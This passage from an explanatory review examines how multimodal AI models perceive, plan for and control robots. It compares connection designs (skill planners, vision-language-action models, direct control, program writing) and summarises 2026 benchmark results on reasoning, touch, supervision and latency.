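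In progress classification, the model decides which fifth of a task the robot has reached, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time, more often than earlier DeepMind models or its rivals on the same test. Blind guessing would score about 20% if the five brackets were equally common. A robot could use these estimates to notice that it has stopped making progress and try again. Relying on them alone to decide that a job is done would be risky. The accuracy score also doesn't separate harmless errors, such as judging a task 50% done when it is 65% done, from serious ones, such as judging a half-tied bag finished.

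ER 2 can also divide work between different robots. DeepMind's demonstration pairs Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik, with the two-armed Franka F3 Duo. It shows that one model can direct two very different machines through a handover, though Hansen and Xu report no success rate. Instrument reading now covers rulers, digital displays, linear scales and liquid thermometers, and DeepMind tested it on ten types of instrument.

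Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells customers not to use the model in safety-critical settings, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Many pressure gauges are in such settings. Under those terms, the model could help monitor a plant, but the plant would still need its existing alarms and inspections.

### Where the models still fail

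ERQA and the gauge test on which ER 1.6 scored 93% come from DeepMind, which makes the model. *RoboVista*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues, offers a broader test, written mostly at UC Berkeley with co-authors at Princeton and DeepMind. Robotics experts wrote 474 multiple-choice questions, each about a decision a real robot has to make. The questions cover 39 kinds of task in farming, factories, homes, surgery, driving and general robot data. A typical question is which of several grasps is most feasible, or whether a gripper has really clamped a thread.

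The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 56.5% right, where random guessing would get 20%. It did best on surgery (76.1%) and homes (63.2%), and worst on farming and factory questions (48.4% each). The paper attributes the farming results to leaves that hide one another and plants that change as they grow. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so today's would probably score higher, but they may still make similar kinds of mistakes. A much larger version of one model family misidentified objects in 20.3% of questions, compared with 30.2% for a small one, but spatial mistakes remained a major source of failure.

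Xie and colleagues also tested whether RoboVista scores relate to performance on real robots. They asked models to estimate the distance between a robot's two grippers and plan the movements that would bring them together. Models with higher RoboVista scores made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation). The researchers then had people tie a surgical knot in 16 stages on a practice wound, following a model's answers. All three models tested got through only two stages before a person had to intervene. Each reasoned correctly about what to do, but the task stopped when it pointed to the wrong place for the gripper to take hold. With up to three interventions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached stage 15 and the other two reached stage 9.

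In the same study, telling models to think step by step lowered accuracy on perception questions for all 11 models tested, by up to 12 percentage points. On planning questions, it helped six models and hurt five.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar divide in much newer models. The Google researchers wrote 544 short questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. By this stricter measure, the top five averaged 85.8%.

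About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Of the failures the researchers examined, 16% involved something partly hidden or overlapping, like the mustard behind the cereal box. More reasoning helped far more on mathematical and rule-following questions than on vision questions. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, and from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

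That is a problem for premise 2, because much of the recent progress in AI has come from models that reason for longer. A robot that misjudges which way a handle points will plan around that error, however well it reasons. Two other tests from the autumn of 2026 support the finding in part. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer, also found consistent weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models and attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to mistakes about things the image doesn't show, such as what lies behind an obstacle, and only 5% to faulty logic. So models still have trouble with inference too, at least when part of the scene is hidden.

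Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the 73% describes the models' blind spots and doesn't measure how often a model errs in an ordinary kitchen. An AI model sorted the errors, although a second one produced almost the same figure, 72%. Many of the images are synthetic. Most importantly for robots, the models had no tools, so they couldn't zoom in or measure with code as ER 1.6 does, and none of the 18 was built for robotics. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2% on vision even by the strict measure, so the weakness is shrinking.

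A robot can also move its camera, which a model taking an exam cannot do. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so asking again about the same picture often won't help. But when one of the better models failed a set of four variants, it usually failed just one and got the other three right every time, so a small change in the picture was often enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one. For a robot in front of a shelf or a gauge, a second photograph from a different angle may therefore help more than thinking longer about the first.

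## Four ways to connect a multimodal model to a robot

A model that can find a mug in a picture still needs some way to move an arm. Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) connected twelve language models to simulated and real robots in several ways, and found that a model's results depended as much on the robot's body and the type of connection as on the model itself.

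Most of these connections end in ordinary control software that doesn't use AI. A calculation called inverse kinematics converts the gripper's intended position and tilt into an angle for each joint, and a motor controller moves the joints to those angles. The designs differ in what the model supplies, which can be the name of a ready-made skill, short sequences of movements, one gripper position at a time, or a program. The instruction "put the mug in the sink" illustrates the differences.

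### Choosing a ready-made skill

In a planner design, the model decides what to do next and a separate skill moves the robot. A skill is a policy for one short job, such as picking up a mug. The approach goes back to SayCan, a system built at Google for a kitchen robot and described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022). The robot had 551 skills, including picking things up, putting them down, opening drawers and driving to places in the room.

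SayCan's starting point was a weakness of language models. If a person says they have spilled a drink, a model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has none and couldn't use one. SayCan therefore doesn't let the model write its own plan. It gives every skill on the list a score:

score = p(skill is the right next step | instruction, steps so far) × p(skill succeeds | current situation)

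The first probability comes from the language model, which rates how well the skill's description continues the text. The second comes from a network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The reward was 1 if an attempt worked and 0 if it failed, so the network's prediction of the reward is also its estimate of the chance of success. Three people watched a video of each attempt, which counted as a success if at least two of them agreed that it had worked.

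Suppose the robot is standing at a table with the mug in view and nothing in its gripper. With invented numbers, four of the scores might be:

| Skill | Right next step | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug in the sink | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Pick up the mug | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.320 |
| Go to the sink | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.009 |

The language model alone would have started with the final step, but that step's chance of success is too low because the robot can't put down a mug it isn't holding. The robot picks up the mug, adds that step to the text and scores the whole list again. It stops when "done" gets the highest score.

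The text records which skills the robot ran, but not whether they worked. If the mug slips out of the gripper, the language model still treats the pick as finished and favours going to the sink, which the robot can do empty-handed. The mistake shows up only at the sink, when the chance of putting down the mug is close to zero. SayCan's language model couldn't see, but a multimodal model in the same role can look at the gripper before choosing the next skill. The robot is still limited to the skills on the list, so it can't turn off a tap unless someone has prepared a skill for that.

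### Training the model to produce movements

A vision-language-action model has no list of skills and outputs the movements itself.

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) named this kind of model in *RT-2* and built one that writes movements as text. Each command has eight parts. One indicates whether the task is over, three give the change in the gripper's position, three the change in its rotation, and one sets how far it opens. The researchers divided the range of each part except the first into 256 equal steps, so a command becomes eight whole numbers.

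When asked what the robot should do to put the mug in the sink, the model might answer "0 131 128 96 128 128 128 255". If the gripper can move up to 10 cm either way in one command, a difference of 1 in a position number is about 0.8 mm and 128 means no change, so the 96 lowers the gripper by about 2.5 cm. The camera then takes a new picture, and the model writes eight more numbers.

Some language models already have a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the team could use those for movements. In another model, they overwrote the 256 least-used tokens. They trained on robot demonstrations and web data together, because models trained only on robot data at this stage generalised less well. There were 130,000 demonstrations, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. They came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen.

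The web data improved RT-2's choice of what to do with the movements in its demonstrations, but did not teach it new ones. It could pick a rock as an improvised hammer, or put an object next to a particular number or icon that had never appeared in its robot data. RT-2 was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion weights, ran on chips in a data centre and produced one to three commands a second. A version with 5 billion weights produced about five a second.

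Folding a shirt with two arms requires much faster control. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), sends up to 50 commands a second. For a robot with two arms, each command typically contains 14 numbers, and π0 predicts 50 commands at once, or 700 numbers. Writing them one token at a time, as RT-2 does, would take 700 steps. π0 uses a method called flow matching to produce them all together in ten steps.

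Flow matching starts with random numbers and shifts them in stages until they form a sensible movement. To train the network to make those shifts, the researchers mix a demonstrated movement with random noise and have the network predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Training minimises

L(θ) = E ‖ v(X, o, τ; θ) − (A − ε) ‖², where X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

- A is the demonstrated sequence of 50 commands.
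- ε is the noise, a sequence of the same size filled with random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero.
- τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the demonstration.
- X is the mixture itself, which is what the network receives.
- o is the observation: two or three camera images, the instruction and the angles of the robot's joints.
- v is the direction the network predicts, and θ stands for the network's weights.
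- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences between the predicted direction and the correct one, A − ε.
- E is the average over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ.

(Black and colleagues print the correct direction as ε − A. That looks like a slip, since their own procedure for producing movements only works with A − ε.)

Suppose one number in the sequence is 0.8 in the demonstration and −0.4 in the noise. If τ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. On the robot there is no demonstration, so the model starts with pure noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted direction. If every prediction were perfect, the number would rise from −0.4 to 0.8 in steps of 0.12.

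The noise helps when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose a kettle stands between the mug and the sink, and half the demonstrations went around it to the left and half to the right. A network trained to match the demonstrated movements as closely as possible on average would steer between the two and hit the kettle. With flow matching, some random starting points become paths to the left and others become paths to the right. Once a half-formed movement leans left, the network completes it to the left because the demonstrations that resemble it also went left.

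### Why movements come in short sequences

π0 takes 73 milliseconds to predict a sequence of commands on a consumer graphics card. Encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds, processing the whole observation takes 32, and the ten flow-matching steps take 27. The arm runs at 50 commands a second, so it needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, and a model this slow could not keep up if it predicted one command at a time.

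Predicting 50 commands at once gives the robot a second's worth of movement. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots carry out the first 25, which takes half a second, and then π0 predicts a new sequence from new camera images. Two slower types of arm run 16 commands over 0.8 seconds. Longer sequences also reduce drift, because fewer predictions are needed and so fewer can go wrong. Ten seconds of movement at 50 commands a second requires 20 predictions instead of 500.

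The drawback is that the robot doesn't use new images while it carries out a sequence. If somebody moves the mug just after a prediction, the gripper may close on empty air. Running only the first half of each sequence is a compromise. The team also tried averaging overlapping predictions but dropped this because the robot did worse.

Physical Intelligence kept this basic design in π0.7, which has a main network of 4 billion weights and a separate one of 860 million that produces the movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) mainly changed what the model receives along with the images. Its instructions can include the next small step in words, such as "open the fridge door", and a computer-generated picture of what the scene should look like shortly afterwards. For the mug, the picture might show it standing in the sink. During training, the model also received labels that recorded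 how fast the robot had worked, how well it had done on a scale of 1 to 5, and where it had made mistakes, so failed attempts could be used as training data. When the robot is working, its operators can ask for a fast, high-quality performance with no mistakes.

### Direct control by a general-purpose model

In direct control, a general-purpose model chooses the gripper's positions itself, without any training on robot data for the purpose. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that no trained policy come between the model and the robot, and that nobody adjust the model's weights for the robot or the task. The paper tests GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and two other models on a two-armed robot.

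For the mug, their control loop would go like this:

1. The model receives the instruction, a picture from a camera on the robot's head, one from each wrist, and the current positions of both grippers.
2. It estimates where the mug is and requests a point above it. The command gives only the values it wants to change, for example right_x = 0.20, right_y = −0.40, right_z = 0.95 and right_gripper = 1. Positions are in metres, and 1 means fully open.
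3. Ordinary software checks whether the arm can reach that point, plans a path and sends it to the joints at 25 steps a second. If the point is out of reach, the robot stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. The model receives new pictures and is told how far the gripper ended up from the target. The wrist camera shows the handle 3 cm to one side, so the next command corrects for that.
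5. The model lowers the gripper, closes it and lifts. It looks again to see if the mug has come along, then moves to the sink and repeats the process there.

The model has to look more than once because it must work out distances from flat colour pictures. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares Astra's distance estimates with the true values in three examples. The average errors were between 1.9 and 3.8 cm, small enough for the robot to approach a mug but too large for it to take the mug by the handle.

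Zhou and colleagues also differ in writing each command as a change from the gripper's present position, with a displacement, a rotation, a gripper value and a limit on the number of control steps. A command can specify at most 20 cm of travel and a quarter turn, which limits the damage from one bad estimate. But the software checks only that the arm can make the movement, so the model has to plan a path around the kettle. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their system doesn't guarantee a path without collisions.

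In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model writes a short note with each command, describing the scene and giving the reason for the move. The system keeps all the text but only the last two sets of pictures. If a bowl in the sink no longer appears in those pictures, the model can take the bowl into account only if its notes mention it.

### Writing a program

A model can also write code that controls the robot after the model has finished. For the mug it might produce something like this:

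```
mug = find("mug")
open_gripper()
move_above(mug)
move_to(mug)
close_gripper()
if gripper_is_empty():
    start_again()
lift()
sink = find("sink")
move_above(sink)
lower_into(sink)
open_gripper()
```

In Code as Policies, an early system, a language model wrote programs that called existing functions for vision and movement, such as "find" and "move_above". Somebody has to write these functions first. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the approach inflexible, because the hard part, deciding exactly where to grip, is left to geometry that engineers work out by hand.

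Newer models can write more of the lower layers themselves. Berman and colleagues had them write a Python function that reads a robot's sensors and returns the next motor command, then let it control the robot. In a variant, the model wrote the code for training a small policy, including the rule for rewarding it, and then used the trained policy. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program for playing the piano with two robot hands. The program sends 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second, far faster than Astra could choose them. Astra improved the program through practice runs in simulation, without seeing a reference solution.

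A model can also combine direct control with program writing. In a trial described in *VICTR* (2026), Astra first wrote its own control program, which sent gripper targets to a real robot 30 times a second and stopped it if a movement was unsafe. The researchers then froze the program, and Astra used it to move the arms in every later attempt.

A program written by a model still handles only the situations it was written for. The mug program above checks for an empty gripper, but it would lower the mug onto a wine glass in the sink. The program does run the same way every time, and an engineer can test it before a customer uses it, which is useful in factories.

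### The speed gap

Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested produced 0.2 to 0.4 a second without extra reasoning, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even if the models were ten times faster, the robot would fall long before the next command arrived. To find out what the models could do at all, the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated each command.

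Reasoning widens the gap. With a high reasoning setting, two of Anthropic's models typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra guided a simulated humanoid over an obstacle course. A 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours of computing in total.

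An arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while it waits for its next command, so it can use direct control today. If putting a mug in the sink takes a dozen commands at ten seconds each, the job takes at least two minutes. That may be acceptable if the mug stays put, but it is too slow to catch a mug sliding off the table.

A robot's command rate doesn't show how often it takes in new information. π0 sends 50 commands a second but processes new images only twice a second. A robot under direct control may follow a smooth path at 25 steps a second, even though the whole path was planned from one set of pictures several seconds old. SayCan's planner makes a choice only after a skill finishes, so it can't stop one that is going wrong. A hand-written program can read a force sensor in every cycle and stop the robot within a fraction of a second, if its author included that check.

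### Layered systems

Most tasks need careful thought only occasionally, but the arm needs commands constantly. Many robot makers therefore combine a slow model that plans with a fast policy that controls movement. SayCan already had this structure, but planners can now process images, and a single vision-language-action model can replace hundreds of separate skills.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family is a current example. Parada describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as the high-level part, which talks to people, plans the steps and follows progress, while the vision-language-action model, also called Gemini Robotics 2, turns each step into motor commands. A third model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is a smaller vision-language-action model that runs on the robot's own computer.

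If someone asks this system to put the mug in the sink, ER 2 first looks at the kitchen. It may see a pan in the way and decide to move that before fetching the mug. It then calls the vision-language-action model, which handles one step at a time, and watches the video while that model produces the movements. If the mug slips, ER 2 can repeat the step, change the plan or ask a person for help. Google DeepMind has built a test of whether ER 2 asks for help when it is unsure and whether it refuses to call for an unsafe movement. According to the company's *Gemini Robotics 2* page, users can also redirect the robot in everyday language while it is working.

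The two layers have to communicate, and words can leave out details the arm needs. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, which is why π0.7 can also receive a picture of the intended result. In Helix, from the humanoid robot company Figure, the slow model sends a list of numbers instead of words to a policy that issues 200 commands a second. Nobody can read those numbers as a plan, so it is harder to tell which layer made a mistake.

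In the Galbot Team's version of hybrid control, the general-purpose model, Astra, reviews the movements proposed by a policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The policy proposes 50 steps. Astra either lets the robot carry out the first one to fifteen of them or replaces them with one to five steps of its own, and then looks again. The policy generates most of the movement, but Astra still has to examine every proposal, so much of the delay remains. The experiments in the next section compare such combinations with either model alone.

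### Data, connections, new instructions and repairs

Speed is only one of the things a buyer would have to consider.

| | Planner with skills | Vision-language-action model | Direct control | Program writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Skills run at full speed; the model chooses between them | 1–5 commands a second for RT-2, 20–50 for π0 | One new target every few seconds or slower | As fast as the program runs, 20–30 commands a second in the examples above |
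| Robot data | Training for every skill | Thousands of hours, plus more for difficult tasks | None | None |
| Network connection | Between skills, if the model is in the cloud | Not needed if the model fits on a local computer | Needed throughout | Needed only while the model writes |
| New instruction | Works if the list has the necessary skills | Works if the movements resemble the training data | Any instruction, within the model's precision | Needs a new program |
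| Who can repair a failure | An engineer who adds or retrains a skill | Someone who can collect data and retrain | The model on its next look, or a person who rewrites its instructions | Anyone who can read the code, or the model |

Direct control and program writing also need written preparation, which the data row doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues told Astra where the arms were mounted, how high the table was, how far the arms could reach and what each axis meant. They also described each task and how the benchmark would score it. Someone has to write the notes about the robot for every new machine, but that is much less work than recording demonstrations. Black and colleagues trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and adapting it took another 5 hours for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the most complex.

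Direct control is the design most vulnerable to a bad connection. Astra is far too large to run on a robot, and Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would probably need a small local model in case the internet fails. π0 can run on a computer in the same room, where a Wi-Fi link adds only about 13 milliseconds. On a layered robot, ER 2 could plan over the internet while On-Device 2 handles the movements. If the connection dropped, the robot could finish its current step but would have no planner to choose the next one.

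Robots often fail to carry out new instructions for physical reasons, even when the model understands them. To "put the mug in the sink upside down", SayCan needs a skill that turns mugs over, and a vision-language-action model needs to have been trained on a similar wrist movement. Under direct control, the model can request the rotation straight away, but it must keep hold of the mug and avoid the tap while turning it. A written program can also include the rotation, if the grip it specifies leaves room for the wrist to turn.

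When a robot follows a planner or a program, it is fairly easy to find out what went wrong, since the list of steps or the code shows how far the robot had got. A vision-language-action model may output only a stream of movements, and the usual remedy is more demonstrations. Ai and colleagues offer another that doesn't require programming, in which a person talks their model, π0.7, through an unfamiliar job one step at a time. They did this to get it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, then trained the model on the recorded instructions so that it could generate the steps itself. This helps when the robot does things in the wrong order, but if the gripper keeps losing hold of a mug's handle, someone will probably still have to collect more data.

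## Does better reasoning produce better movement?

A robot may work out that the cereal box has to move before the mustard jar and still knock over the vinegar as it reaches in. Premise 3 is that skill at seeing and reasoning carries over into movement. Roboticists tested this premise intensively in 2026, mostly by connecting Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to simulated robots.

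In these tests, "better reasoning" can mean either using a newer model, which may reason better than an older one, or letting the same model reason longer before it acts. Newer models have moved robots better, though the gains have been uneven. Longer reasoning has usually made little difference.

### Direct control in July and November

In July, Berman and colleagues compared direct control with writing a program, supervising a trained policy and training a new one. For manipulation they used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for one robot arm, such as putting a plate on a stove. Under direct control, a model received a picture and force readings after every movement. Each model attempted each of the 40 tasks five times. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of its 200 attempts, and many models never succeeded. Newer models got further before failing. Claude Opus 4.6,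 for example, reached, touched and gripped the right object much more often than Opus 4, though it rarely completed the task.

Letting the models reason for longer barely changed the results. In manipulation it made no major difference to any Claude model, and across all the models it seemed to hurt performance slightly. The clearest exception was Mythos Preview, whose score for steering a four-legged robot using a ready-made walking policy rose from 40 to 54 out of 100 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Berman and colleagues suspect that long reasoning interferes with quick reactions.

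A small measuring aid helped much more. The researchers added a movable mark to the gripper camera's picture, and the model could ask which object lay under the mark and how far away it was. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%, while full depth maps hardly helped. As with the pressure gauges, a measurement helped the model more than additional text about the same picture.

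By November, direct control looked much better. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra on nine LIBERO tasks and added a constant error to every movement command. Opus 5.5 still completed 53% of its attempts and Astra 78%. Both had depth cameras and software that steered the gripper to any point they named, so better tools account for an unknown part of the improvement since July. Separating the effect of the tools from that of the models would require testing the July models with the November tools.

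### What Astra does well and badly

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team compared Astra alone, Astra supervising Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and π0.5 alone. All trials ran in simulation, each with a robot arm or hand that π0.5 had already learned to move.

| Test | Trials per method | Astra alone (direct control) | Astra with π0.5 (hybrid control) | π0.5 alone |
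|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo: ten tasks, two arms | 50 | 26% | 48% | about 16% |
| RoboLab: ten simpler tasks, one arm | 50 | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| Hands with jointed fingers: ten tasks, average score out of 100 | 50 | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |
| RoboCasa kitchens: single actions π0.5 had trained on | 25 | 28% | 52% | 52% |
| RoboCasa kitchens: longer tasks it had trained on | 25 | 16% | 28% | 12% |
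| RoboCasa kitchens: longer tasks it had not trained on | 25 | 56% | 36% | 4% |

The 16% for RoboDojo should be treated with caution because the Galbot Team did not run π0.5 from the same starting positions. They took the figure from published results and adjusted it to match their mixture of tasks. They also chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 did badly, to leave room for improvement. The other two RoboDojo figures have a margin of error of about 12 to 13 percentage points either way, with 50 trials per method.

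The kitchen tests distinguish more clearly than the other tests between knowing what to do and being able to do it. On longer tasks that π0.5 had never trained on, Astra on its own succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts and π0.5 in one. On single actions that π0.5 had practised, it succeeded almost twice as often as Astra. Few of those actions are hard to understand, but they require well-practised movement.

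The results on RoboDojo split the same way between tasks. Astra scored 100 out of 100 at sorting objects into categories when it worked alone, and 71 with the policy's help. It did better with help at folding clothes, where it scored 100 instead of 40, and at building a tower, where it scored 64 instead of 12. On RoboLab, which consists mainly of picking up the right object with one arm and putting it in the right place, Astra failed only one attempt in 50.

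Finding a route is another job where most of the difficulty is in deciding where to go. The Galbot Team had Astra follow written directions through simulated buildings using one forward-facing camera, while ordinary software carried out each 25-centimetre step and 30-degree turn. Astra reached the goal in 46 of 50 trials on one set of directions, while the best specialised navigation models reached it in 36. Astra was much less efficient when it was given only the name of an object to find. It found the object in 41 of 50 trials on one set of homes and 28 of 50 on another, often after long detours.

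Astra did worst with hands that have jointed fingers. When it closed all the fingers at once, it sometimes pushed the object away, and when it lifted with two fingers, the grip was sometimes too weak. In one trial it reported success although an egg that should have been standing upright lay on its side. The policy had been given 100 demonstrations of each of these tasks.

To find out whether gripping was the whole problem, the Galbot Team started some trials with the object already in the hand. Astra and a policy trained by trial and error on only this movement each had to keep a cylinder or a block turning at a set speed. The specialised policy kept the block within tolerance of its target angle 63.5% of the time and Astra 4.4%, although neither dropped it. To keep an object turning, some fingers must let go and take a new hold while the others support it, but Astra mostly kept its existing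 grip.

Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, found the same weakness outside simulation. They sorted 16 household tasks by the kind of contact each one demands, and had Astra attempt each task three times on a real robot with two-fingered grippers:

- When Astra only had to grip an object sensibly and line it up, as in hanging a hat on a rack, it succeeded in 80% of attempts (12 of 15).
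- When it also had to control force, as in opening a drawer without dragging the cabinet along, it succeeded in 47.6% (10 of 21).
- When it had to let go and take hold again while applying force, as in unscrewing a bottle cap, it failed all 12 attempts.

With only twelve attempts, all of them failures, Astra's true success rate on the last group could still be as high as about one in five. But it also failed every attempt at that group in a matching simulation, where its results for the other two groups were similar, at 66.7% and 47.6%.

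### Why contact is harder than planning

Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on 164 simulated tasks and labelled each by what it requires. Astra succeeded in 73% of trials on tasks that depend on understanding an instruction, a symbol or a rule, and in 36% on tasks that need precision. Many tasks have more than one label, so comparing these groups can't isolate a single ability. Astra's instructions in these trials included worked examples.

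They then built LIBERO-GeoMotion, a benchmark whose goals are easy to understand but require difficult movements, such as passing a long bar through a narrow opening or standing a book upright in a slot. Without examples, Astra completed 4 of 36 scenes (11.1%).

Astra attempted five tasks five times each on a real two-armed robot, with no examples, and succeeded in 40% of attempts. It moved a small block to a container every time, but never grasped a mango that lay beside a peach and was longer than the gripper's opening. To grasp it, the robot had to turn its gripper across the mango's short side and approach at an angle. Sometimes Astra tried a grip that could not fit, and sometimes it lowered the arm into the peach. In another task it knocked over a shelf.

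In many of these failures, a movement that looked sensible by itself made the next one impossible. In a block-insertion task, Astra gripped the block well but turned the wrist the wrong way, and the joint reached its limit before the block was in position. In simulation, it opened a drawer to put a bowl inside, and the open drawer blocked its path to the bowl.

Slowness can't be the full explanation. The Galbot Team paused the simulation while Astra planned a simulated humanoid's steps, and the humanoid still never reached the goal in five tries. Two kinds of missing information probably explain more.

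Touch is one of them. On five simulated tasks, such as plugging in an HDMI connector, Astra succeeded in 14% of trials with cameras alone. Its success rate rose to 30% when Zhou and colleagues also gave it pictures from touch sensors in the fingers, and to 50% when they gave it the measured forces as text. These results support part of Brooks's complaint about robots without touch. They also suggest that a general model can use touch if someone supplies it in a form the model already handles well.

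The other is experience of movement, which is scarce in the web data that general models learn from. Adding demonstrations to Astra's instructions, without changing its weights, raised its success on LIBERO-GeoMotion from 11.1% to 50%. On the real robot, a single demonstration of a similar task raised success from 40% to 80%. In a separate comparison, written steps helped, recorded movements helped further, and pictures of the start and end of the task made results worse.

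It is unclear how far examples can replace training. *VICTR* describes a pilot with a real two-armed robot in which demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped a version of π0.5 built to learn from them. Astra was already a capable planner, but it had trouble choosing a grip that suited an object's shape and adjusting heights to avoid collisions.

### When supervision helps and when it hurts

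In July, Berman and colleagues had each model supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, on the 40 LIBERO tasks. The supervisor could accept, edit or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. Every supervised version did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone, although combining reasoning with trained movement should beat either one if they have opposite strengths. Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 or 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often.

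Two months later, Astra's supervision roughly tripled the published success rate of π0.5 on the RoboDojo tasks. Much of the disagreement disappears once the policy's own success rate enters the calculation. A supervisor can rescue attempts that the policy would have failed, and it can spoil attempts that the policy would have completed, so

success with supervision = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

Supervision helps only if r/s is larger than p/(1 − p), where p is the policy's own success rate, s is the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils, and r is the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. A supervisor that spoils 10% of successes and rescues 40% of failures would raise a policy's success rate from 16% to 48%, but would lower a 95% success rate to 87.5%.

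The July researchers had chosen a policy that was already good at its tasks, while the September team had chosen tasks that its policy did poorly. Other results fit this account. Berman and colleagues invented three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all improved on it, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The gain was small, and each model had only 36 attempts. In Galbot's kitchens, π0.5 completed 13 of 25 single actions both with and without supervision, but not the same 13, because supervision rescued some attempts and spoiled as many others. For example, the policy set up a coffee mug in three of five attempts by itself, but never with Astra in charge.

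Astra may also be a better supervisor than the July models. But the two studies used different policies and tasks as well as different supervisors, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to the model.

The policy must also suit the task. On RoboLab, Astra did slightly worse with π0.5's proposals than without them, because the policy had no training on those tasks and Astra used some of its decisions to correct poor proposals. The difference was three trials out of 50, which could be due to chance.

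Zhang, Jin and colleagues point to another obstacle, which is that a policy may not be able to follow its supervisor's corrections. Policies learn from task instructions such as "put the milk in the basket", rather than corrections such as "push right, slightly". When the researchers added such corrections to the instructions of a policy whose arm was drifting off course, its success rate fell from 42% to 16%. They therefore used Claude Opus 5.5's estimates of the drift to train the part of the policy that produces movements to follow corrections given through a separate input.

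With a constant error on every command, success on nine LIBERO tasks rose from 9% for the policy alone to 87% with Opus 5.5. With an error that varied between attempts, it rose from 42% to 84%. Opus 5.5 could also correct a misheard request. If the robot had set off for the cream cheese when the user wanted milk, it retraced its movements with the gripper open, then started the new instruction. The robot completed 91% to 100% of such requests.

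This is good evidence for premise 3, because the robot did better when the researchers swapped in a more accurate reasoning model without retraining the policy. It is weaker evidence about ordinary failures. The policy had already learned all nine tasks, and a fixed offset is an unusually simple fault that a technician could remove by recalibrating the arm. By contrast, when a bottle cap slips halfway through a turn, no single correction stays valid for the next few seconds.

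### What the reasoning costs in time and tokens

On the humanoid's obstacle course, Astra took almost 40 seconds per call and was still 6.5 metres from the goal at the end of its fifth attempt. A specialised planner for the same robot took about 0.08 seconds per plan and reached the goal in 13 seconds.

A robot arm can wait while a model reasons, but each attempt then takes a long time. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt on a harder version of LIBERO and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, roughly ten times as long as trained policies. On the real robot, some attempts took about 20 minutes because Astra had to correct itself repeatedly.

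Direct control used 1.13 billion tokens across the 50 RoboDojo trials, or about 23 million per trial. Almost 98% of these were input the model had already processed, because each call includes the earlier pictures and text again. Providers usually charge much less for this repeated input. Astra generated only about 42,000 tokens per trial.

In the supervised RoboDojo trials, π0.5 produced 86% of the movement steps, but token use fell by only 45%, to 625 million, because Astra reviewed every proposal. In the kitchens, supervision increased the typical number of calls per attempt from 85 to 108.

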